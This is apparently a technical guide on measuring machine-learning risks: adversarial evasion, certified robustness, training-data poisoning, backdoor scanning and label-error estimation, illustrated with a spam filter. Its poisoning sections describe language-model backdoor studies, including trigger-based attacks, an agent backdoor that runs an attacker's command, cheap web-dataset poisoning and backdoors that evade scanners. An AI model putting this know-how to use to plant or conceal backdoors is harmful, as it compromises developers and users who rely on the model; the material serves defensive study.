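Researchers disagree about whether software can replace the expert. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that builds an attack for each defence from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better.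 Because the tool relies on known components, it could still miss a weakness that only a new kind of attack would expose.

These scores are for image classifiers, so the operators of the email filter cannot use them. They can copy the method by rerunning a fixed set of varied attacks after every major change and occasionally having someone who knows how the filter works try to fool it.

### What a certificate adds

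A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit will alter the model's output, so it also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classifies them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common class. If the model puts a noisy copy in that class with probability p_A, and in the runner-up class with probability p_B, then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

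R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Testers often assume the worst case, in which the model assigns all the remaining copies to the runner-up. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A is 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A is 0.99.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, so an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the classifier most vulnerable to such a move has a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. Even for that classifier, more than half of the cloud stays on the correct side of the boundary as long as the move is shorter than R, which is why the method works.

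Testers can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which testers classify 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower estimate of p_A, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If the estimate is not above one half, they give no certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower estimate is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8σ.

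More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% standard accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they could certify 12%, using one with 44% standard accuracy.

These radii are small. Brightening every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one step out of 255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, although nobody would notice the change. A certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover it, and generally does not cover rotating or cropping the image, or sticking a patch on it. The model may well withstand such changes, but there is no proof. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the method cannot guarantee anything beyond the ℓ2 ball without further assumptions about the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective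 Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes.

An attacker can respond by exceeding the limit, which the proof does not cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as an example of an adaptive attack on certified defences. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a team that certifies the smoothed version and then deploys the original model has no guarantee.

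When a model has both a certificate and an attack result, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, a range of 0.4 points, which is narrower than most risk estimates. But the model's standard accuracy is only 44.73%, too low for most purposes.

As of 2026, defences for multimodal systems, which handle images as well as text, are no better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence satisfactorily combines proof, practical robustness and scalability across the attacks that matter for these systems. Adversarial training transfers poorly between threat models, and certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. Smoothing would do little for the email filter, because ℓ2 distance does not suit text.

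### Storing results so that the team can reuse them

A project faces several kinds of altered input, some from attackers and some from bad weather or a dirty lens. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, proposed an early way to keep all the test results together and calculate risk figures from them. They store each result in a table with several dimensions, which they call a risk tensor:

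R(i, j, k, ℓ) = Lᵢ(f(xⱼ + δₖ,ℓ)).

Here xⱼ is a test input, δₖ,ℓ is sample ℓ of the k-th kind of change, and Lᵢ is one way of scoring the damage from the model's output. Averaging the entries for one situation, such as fog, gives a key risk indicator ρᵢ. The overall risk is a weighted average of these indicators, ρ = Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and can reflect how often each situation occurs.

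This lets a team change the weights without running the model again. In the email example, the filter misses 5% of ordinary spam and 43% of reworked spam. If 1% of spam is reworked, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 43%, or about 5.4%. If 10% is reworked, the overall miss rate is 8.8%.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tested the method on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotations, random noise, rain, fog and three standard attacks. Adding noise or ordinary image variations during training helped against random and adversarial changes by similar amounts. A different training objective helped only against the attacks, and that gain may not hold up, because the attacks were off-the-shelf and such gains have often vanished under adaptive attacks. The final score weighted every indicator equally, so it ranked the networks but did not estimate their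 risk in any real setting.

The stored results for fog stay valid as long as the model does, but results for attacks go out of date when someone invents a better attack. RobustBench therefore lists the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack score, though it does not weight results by how likely an attack is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) does include the frequency of attacks in its cost model, but it assumes that every attack on an undefended model succeeds and every attack on a robust one fails. A team could replace both assumptions with its own test results.

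### From the laboratory to the field

Laboratory tests often give attackers more knowledge than they would have in practice. Raff and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the danger. They write that attacks with imperfect knowledge succeed at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access, and cite Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. The experiment in that paper doesn't support such a simple comparison.

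Richards and colleagues studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate, finds adversarial examples for it and sends them to the victim's model in the hope that they will work there too. In this experiment, the attacker could not query the victim's model or see its response. Both models had the same architecture, and the researchers varied how many classes and how much training data the two models shared.

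The paper measures success as the fall in the victim's accuracy, which is not an attack success rate. If a model was 60% accurate before the attack, a fall of 33 points means the attack worked on 55% of the images it had classified correctly. The fall could reach 100 points only for a perfect model. All three listed experiments use a surrogate, so the paper provides no full-access result for comparison. One combination, with half the classes and 75% of the data in common, produced a fall of 35%, slightly above the supposed maximum.

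The attacker had one advantage, a large ε of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the RobustBench limit. So imperfect knowledge does seem to be a real obstacle, but its effect was hard to predict. On CIFAR-100, success rose with the share of common data (a correlation of 0.81) and fell as the models shared more classes (−0.31). On CIFAR-10, both correlations had the opposite sign. Results also varied more from run to run on the larger datasets when the models had less in common. Adversarial training, the usual defence, sometimes lowered the victim's accuracy under attack, by up to 5.9 points.

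These findings are most relevant to models that outsiders cannot query, such as a hospital's internal system, because queries can make up for much of an attacker's missing knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, while attacks that use only the model's final label can match gradient-based attacks if they run for long enough. Similarly, on the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack succeeded about 26% of the time using only the model's scores, and all four attacks together reached 34%.

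The email filter gives a spammer this kind of feedback, at least until the operators notice the test messages, so the operators should not enter 33% in the register based on the transfer experiment. Their weekly retraining may help, since Raff and colleagues suggest that regular retraining makes attacks stop working. The operators can check this by resending the 380 successful messages after the next retraining and counting how many still get through.

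For now, the operators can add this measurement to the evasion entry: "With label-only access and up to 100 versions of each message, made by rewording and adding text, 380 of 950 spam messages (40%) got through." They should also record the date and the filter version. The 40% is the chance of success for a spammer who makes this much effort, and the operators still need to find out how many spammers do.

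## Measuring how much damage poisoned training data can do

The email filter's operators measured evasion by sending altered messages to a copy of the finished model. Poisoning happens before training, so testing it takes longer. The operators have to alter some of the training data as an attacker would, retrain the filter, and compare it with one trained on the original data.

### How a poisoning test works

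As with evasion, the tester starts by stating what the attacker wants and what they can change. The tester then chooses a dose, meaning the number or share of training examples that the attacker alters. Testing several doses is useful because the smallest one that works shows how much access an attacker would need. Each dose needs several training runs, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

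After retraining, the tester measures overall accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate on the attacker's targets. For a backdoor, the targets are inputs that contain the trigger. The tester should also run the model trained on clean data on the same targets, because it will get some of them wrong too.

Suppose the operators run two tests on a week's data. In the first, 500 accounts file 2,000 false reports about one shop's receipts. In the second, an attacker gets 200 phishing messages with an odd phrase in the footer into the training set as legitimate mail. The results might look like this:

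| Measurement | Clean data | 2,000 false reports | 200 messages with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Shop's receipts blocked | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Phishing delivered, without the phrase | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Phishing delivered, with the phrase | 5% | 5% | 90% |

### Why unchanged accuracy does not rule out a backdoor

Neither attack would worry a team that looked only at overall accuracy. The loss depends on how many of the test inputs the attack affects:

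loss of accuracy = q × (e₁ − e₀).

q is the share of test inputs affected, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates on those inputs before and after the attack. The shop's receipts make up about 0.17% of the mail, so a rise of 59 percentage points in their error rate lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. Ordinary mail does not contain the backdoor phrase, so q is zero for that attack and accuracy would look the same even if the backdoor worked every time.

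Once the filter is in use, the attacker decides how many messages contain the trigger phrase, but even 1,000 phishing messages with it in a month would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

Experiments on language models show the same pattern. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes tests on 12 models with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. For 11 of them, the attack success rate exceeded 70% in the attacker's best configuration, while scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. Success depended more on the poison's design than on the model's size, so a team that tests only one design may underestimate the damage.

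### The 250-document study

Earlier research on language models mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of its size. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

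The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

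The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, without further training for a specific task.

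They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If every token had a probability of 1/50, for example, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

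Training on 250 poisoned documents reliably produced a backdoor in all four model sizes, but 100 documents did not reliably produce one in any of them. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model, with Anthropic's chart showing a rise of about 240 for the smallest and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

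Souly and colleagues found much the same in other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

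For another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they fitted a curve to the results. With n training examples, of which β are poisoned, the curve is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Solving it for β shows that a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The number needed also depends on the training settings. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.

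Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal these backdoors either. The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight tests. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's scores whether or not the data was poisoned, but the version trained on poisoned data did better than the one trained on clean data, with 75% against 50% on a set of easy science questions. A team choosing between these two versions by benchmark score would therefore have picked the one with the backdoor. However, each test had only 100 questions, and the difference may be because the poisoned data was more varied.

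A fixed number of documents may be enough because the trigger appears nowhere else, so clean text never contradicts what the model learns about it. If so, the operators of the email filter should count poisoned messages, rather than measure their share, when they test for a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase. Honest users also label the shop's receipts, so the attacker's share of those labels still matters. The figure of 250 comes from language models and can't be used as an estimate for a spam filter.

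### More harmful behaviour and later safety training

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak private data, and that leading models are much larger than the ones tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules. Earlier work found such backdoors harder to create.

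The pretrained models had also not gone through post-training, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tried a simplified version on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could choose examples that counteracted it. A team unaware of the backdoor would have to rely on general training on clean data, which weakened the Pythia backdoor more slowly.

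A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues), tested a more harmful backdoor against full post-training. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the machine.

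The backdoor survived, and the attack worked on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack worked on 10.5% of test requests for the largest model. The harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers to requests without the trigger, and benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of clean models' scores.

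Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. If every request were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to reach 92.7%. Their measure suits an agent that many people use many times, but it is not the chance that any one request goes wrong.

With the rare trigger and a smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. With 200 times as much poison, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the same setup reached 20%. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that an attack needs far more poison to cause a harmful action that has to survive post-training than to cause gibberish.

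### What it costs to poison a public dataset

These experiments assume that the poison gets into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out what getting it there would cost. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Users who download the images after that train on ones that the dataset's maintainers never saw.

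At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, or the larger COYO-700M. The table shows the minimum share of each of five datasets that $1,000 would have bought. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
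| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired web addresses, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their examples. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, an attacker can do more damage for the same money with the newer, larger datasets.

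Carlini and colleagues also simulated the damage by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker could have bought the web addresses hosting those images for $1,000 in total. After training, the model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method on the two datasets they checked.

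A second attack exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. A false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if editors remove the edit from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get false text into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across the language editions they studied. They did not edit any pages, and they expect account blocks and editing limits to keep the real figures lower.

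After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, added a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a day so that moderators could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

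### Rating damage and effort together

A damaging attack may still be a small risk if few people can carry it out. *RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) proposes a Risk Measurement Framework that records both the damage a backdoor attack does and the effort it takes the attacker. The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring information security.

The damage score uses four measures of the attacked model's performance, each between 0 and 1. They are accuracy, average precision (how often the model is right when it assigns a class), average recall (how much of each class it finds) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If mᵢ is the value of each measure after the attack, then

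damage = Σ (1 − mᵢ).

The framework divides effort into the number of steps in the attack, the time it takes and the computing resources it uses. It keeps these separate because steps, seconds and megabytes have no common unit.

Schröder and Breier tried the framework on a neural network that recognises German road signs. They poisoned half the training images, and accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. Precision and recall fell to 0.02 and the F1 score to 0.01. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. They rated the risk as critical, the highest level on a scale from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

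The paper gives a damage score of 4.62, which is impossible because the score is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1 and cannot exceed 4. The listed measurements add up to 3.89 (0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99). For the clean model, the paper gives 0.1, but the listed measurements add up to 0.22. The corrected damage is still close to the maximum, so the mistakes do not change the rating.

The choice of inputs is a bigger problem. The four performance measures overlap, so the score counts much of the same damage several times. The framework also does not require separate results with and without the trigger. If the email filter's operators applied it to ordinary mail, the filter with the backdoor would score the same as the clean one. The effort measure includes the time taken to train the model, even though the victim usually does the training. No input measures how hard it would be to alter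 half of someone's training data, which is probably the greatest obstacle to this attack. Schröder and Breier acknowledge that they have no other attacks to compare the effort with, so it is hard to say whether 21 steps is a lot.

It still makes sense to record the damage alongside the attacker's effort. For the email filter, the number of accounts and false reports measures that effort better than computing time does. The operators could write in the poisoning entry: "After 500 accounts sent 2,000 false reports in one week and the filter was retrained, the share of the shop's receipts it blocked rose from 1% to 60%."

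### Checking the data before training

Source records show where each example came from and who labelled it. A team can use them to exclude suppliers it has no reason to trust and to remove everything from a supplier that turns out to be malicious, though they do not detect poison directly. The email operators could record the age of each reporting account and leave out reports from accounts opened that week. An attacker who knows the rule can open accounts earlier and wait, but waiting slows the attack. For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues regard any decision about which sites to trust as ad hoc at best.

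Checksums such as SHA-256 hashes detect practically every change made after someone computed them, but they also raise many false alarms. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, with the versions online in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still available, 1.8 million (62%) no longer matched. The researchers had found no attack on this dataset, and websites often resize or re-encode their images, so nearly all the mismatches were probably harmless, yet a team that discarded them would lose most of its data.

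Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and so raise fewer false alarms, but an attacker who knows about them can make a poisoned image that still matches. Neither kind of hash helps if the data was poisoned before the maintainers computed the hash. A false spam report already in the data, for instance, would pass every check. Hashes also protect only people who check them, and nearly all the download scripts for FaceScrub ignored the hashes it already included.

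Outlier tests look for examples that differ from the rest, such as text with unusually high perplexity. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that remove suspicious examples before training but gives no detection rates. Souly and colleagues point out that real data contains many harmless outliers, which cause false alarms.

Even a good test for poisoned data can flag mostly clean data. Suppose a test catches 90% of the 2,000 false reports in the email filter's data and wrongly flags 5% of the other 198,000 messages. It flags 1,800 poisoned messages and 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged messages are poisoned. If a fixed number of examples is enough for a backdoor, the attacker can also compensate for the test by planting more. For example, if the test removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs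 250 to get through can plant 2,500.

An attacker who knows about an outlier test can try to make the poisoned data look normal. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and the more effective trigger was an ordinary file path, so there was little for an outlier test to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also describes poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

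Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to plant the poison first and the defender can then inspect the data with any test. This is a good reason to keep old training data and to keep some tests secret. The advantage is smaller for the email filter, because an attacker can see whether this week's reports worked and try something else next week.

### Scanning finished models

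A team that downloads a model usually has no training data to check, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. TrojAI, a US government research programme, compared ways of doing this. According to Resilience Media (2026), one approach looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well as models become larger and more complex. The other approach, which proved more effective, tries many inputs to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that the problem remains difficult and needs more research.

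Microsoft (2026) released research on a scanner for open-weight language models. The scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reveal some of the poisoned training data the model memorised.

The method depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this assumption on a model whose trigger was a topic (an obsession with a fictional series) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to that topic. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that another scanner, BAIT, raised no false alarms on clean models but missed backdoors with an unusual kind of trigger.

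False alarms can also come from differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes in known clean models. The scan detected every backdoored model in the paper, but it flagged two of six clean ones when the researchers changed the learning rate. After they adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that run. The researchers' attempts to hide the backdoor from the scan failed because the signal came from layers that the camouflage did not touch. A backdoor designed specifically to evade this scan might be harder to detect.

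Scans like these need access to the model's weights, so a customer who can use a model only through its supplier's website cannot run them. Microsoft's scanner also does not repair models, and AI News notes that the main option after it flags a model is to discard that model.

A pass is still useful evidence. Suppose the email filter's operators want to start from a pretrained model and think there is a 1% chance that it has a backdoor. If a scanner finds 90% of backdoors and the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can't find, such as one triggered by a topic or something equally unusual, a pass may leave the estimate close to 1%.

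## Finding and counting wrong labels

Some of the 200,000 labels that the email filter's operators collect each week are almost certainly wrong, even if nobody is attacking the filter. The operators need to know roughly how many are wrong and whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of mail. They have no list of true labels to check against, so every method of counting errors has to treat some other source as correct.

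### Three ways to estimate the error rate

The most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to have experts relabel a random sample and treat their judgement as the truth. If they check 1,000 messages and find 60 wrong labels, the estimate is 6%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. A smaller sample may be enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that samples from each class and stops once it reaches a preset target. On 301,353 words and symbols of news text, 1.2% of them mislabelled, the method needed a median of 281 checks.

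The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes. It also assumes that someone has defined what a correct label is. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test document classifiers. The dataset's creators had never defined its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach first had to write criteria for judging the labels. Seven student volunteers then checked every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed the doubtful cases. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

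An earlier review of 16,000 training pages put the rate of wrong labels at 9.8%, while the full review found 10.45% for the training pages. The 0.65-point gap is larger than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that a sample would not reveal.

Another way is to compare two people's labels for the same items. If there are two possible labels and each person independently makes mistakes at rate e, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

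d = 2e(1 − e).

Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, compared two sets of volunteers' labels for 80,476 emails and found that they differed on 10%. The formula gives an error rate of about 5.3% for each set, close to the paper's 5.2%. An error here is a label that differs from what most such volunteers would say. Each set differed from the more careful labels of the collection's organisers on 6.9% of messages, partly because the volunteers called more of the mail spam. Disagreement can understate the error rate because two people who share a misunderstanding will give the same wrong label.

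Disagreement between labellers can also overstate the number of wrong labels, because people may disagree without either being wrong. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, cite an estimate that two thirds of email users want unsolicited advertising from companies they have already bought from, while one third consider it spam. They call such messages gray mail. The most reliable of the four detection methods they tried was to find mass mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients labelled spam. The email filter's operators could count these messages separately instead of giving each one a single correct label.

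The last approach is to train a model on the labels and look for items where its prediction conflicts with the label. The pattern that the model finds across all the labels serves as the truth. This takes little enough effort to run on all 200,000 messages, but it can miss errors that people make consistently, because the model may learn them as correct.

### Confident learning step by step

The best-known search of this kind is confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang released it with a free software package, cleanlab (*Confident Learning*, 2019). Suppose the operators try it on 1,000 messages, 400 labelled spam and 600 labelled legitimate.

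They first need a prediction for each message from a model that was not trained on that message, because a model might have memorised the wrong labels in its training data. They split the messages into four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat until every message has a prediction.

They then set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the model gives to j over the nⱼ messages labelled j:

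tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ p̂(j; x).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for spam and 0.90 for legitimate mail. Each class has its own threshold because models are often more confident about one class than another, and a single cut-off would flag too many messages in one of them.

Next, the operators compare the labels they were given with the ones the model suggests. A message counts as probable spam if its spam probability is at least 0.85, and as probably legitimate if its probability of being legitimate is at least 0.90. With more classes, a message could reach several thresholds, and it would then count towards the most probable of those classes. A message with a spam probability of 0.60 reaches neither threshold, so the operators leave it out of the count. Afterwards they scale the counts up to the number of labels in each class. If 360 of the 400 messages labelled spam reached a threshold, and 18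 of those looked legitimate, the scaled figure is 400 × 18/360 = 20. The full table might be:

| Given label | Appears to be spam | Appears legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The estimated error rate is (20 + 40)/1,000, or 6%. If the sample is typical, about 12,000 labels a week are wrong. In the table, 40 of the 420 messages that appear to be spam (9.5%) have the label "legitimate", while 20 of the 580 that appear legitimate (3.4%) have the label "spam". Unreported spam is therefore probably a bigger problem than mistaken reports.

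Finally, the operators rank the messages for review by their margin:

margin = p̂(given label) − highest p̂ for any other label.

A message labelled legitimate but given a spam probability of 0.92 has a margin of 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, which puts it near the top of the list. The operators would review the 60 messages with the lowest margins.

Those 60 labels are only suspected errors, and some will turn out to be right. The operators should also check a random sample of the other 940. If reviewers confirm that 30 of the 60 are wrong and estimate from the sample that 2% of the rest are too, the total is about 49, or 4.9%. For now, the label noise entry in the register can read: "Confident learning on 1,000 messages estimated that 6% of labels were wrong, 20 marked spam and 40 marked legitimate. Nobody has reviewed them yet."

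### Errors that a model-based search misses

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, their method finds the errors exactly even if the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The proof assumes class-dependent noise, so it does not apply if users mislabel newsletters more often than other legitimate mail.

The method does badly on the tobacco documents. Larson and Leach explain that it assumes wrong labels are rare, while in this dataset they are common and often wrong in the same way. Of the pages labelled "letter" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were really memos. A model trained on such labels learns to classify many memos as letters with high confidence.

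Tests with artificial errors can therefore overstate how well these methods work. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports how well another method ranks wrong labels above correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method averaged 0.995 on the image set CIFAR-10 when the researchers had changed 20% of the labels at random. On labels from human annotators, it scored between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the set of labels. These lower scores are still good, but they mean more false alarms and missed errors.

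People and models may also find different mistakes. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that humans recognised. For email, *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (Kolcz and Cormack, 2009) found that searches based on a classifier's confidence tend to pick out messages that people are likely to mislabel. A hurried second reviewer could easily repeat the original mistake on these messages, so the operators should give the top of the ranked list to their most careful reviewers.

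### Errors in ten widely used test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit of public datasets. It covers ten test sets: six of images, three of text and one of audio. Confident learning flagged labels as possibly wrong, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked them. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged labels.

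Five workers saw each item with its given label and the label the model suggested. They could choose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers thought it applied. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, but the share varied a lot between datasets, with 54 of 275 confirmed for CIFAR-10 and 2,916 of 5,440 for ImageNet.

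The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). These are minimum rates because the workers saw only the items that the method had flagged.

To find out how many errors the flagging missed, experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures and judged 16% of the labels wrong. Since about 89% of the pictures were unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to around 20%. More than half of the additional errors were pictures that fitted both the given label and another one, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a single better label. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether an incomplete label counts as wrong.

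Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but it changed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures a lot. On those pictures, NASNet ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first.

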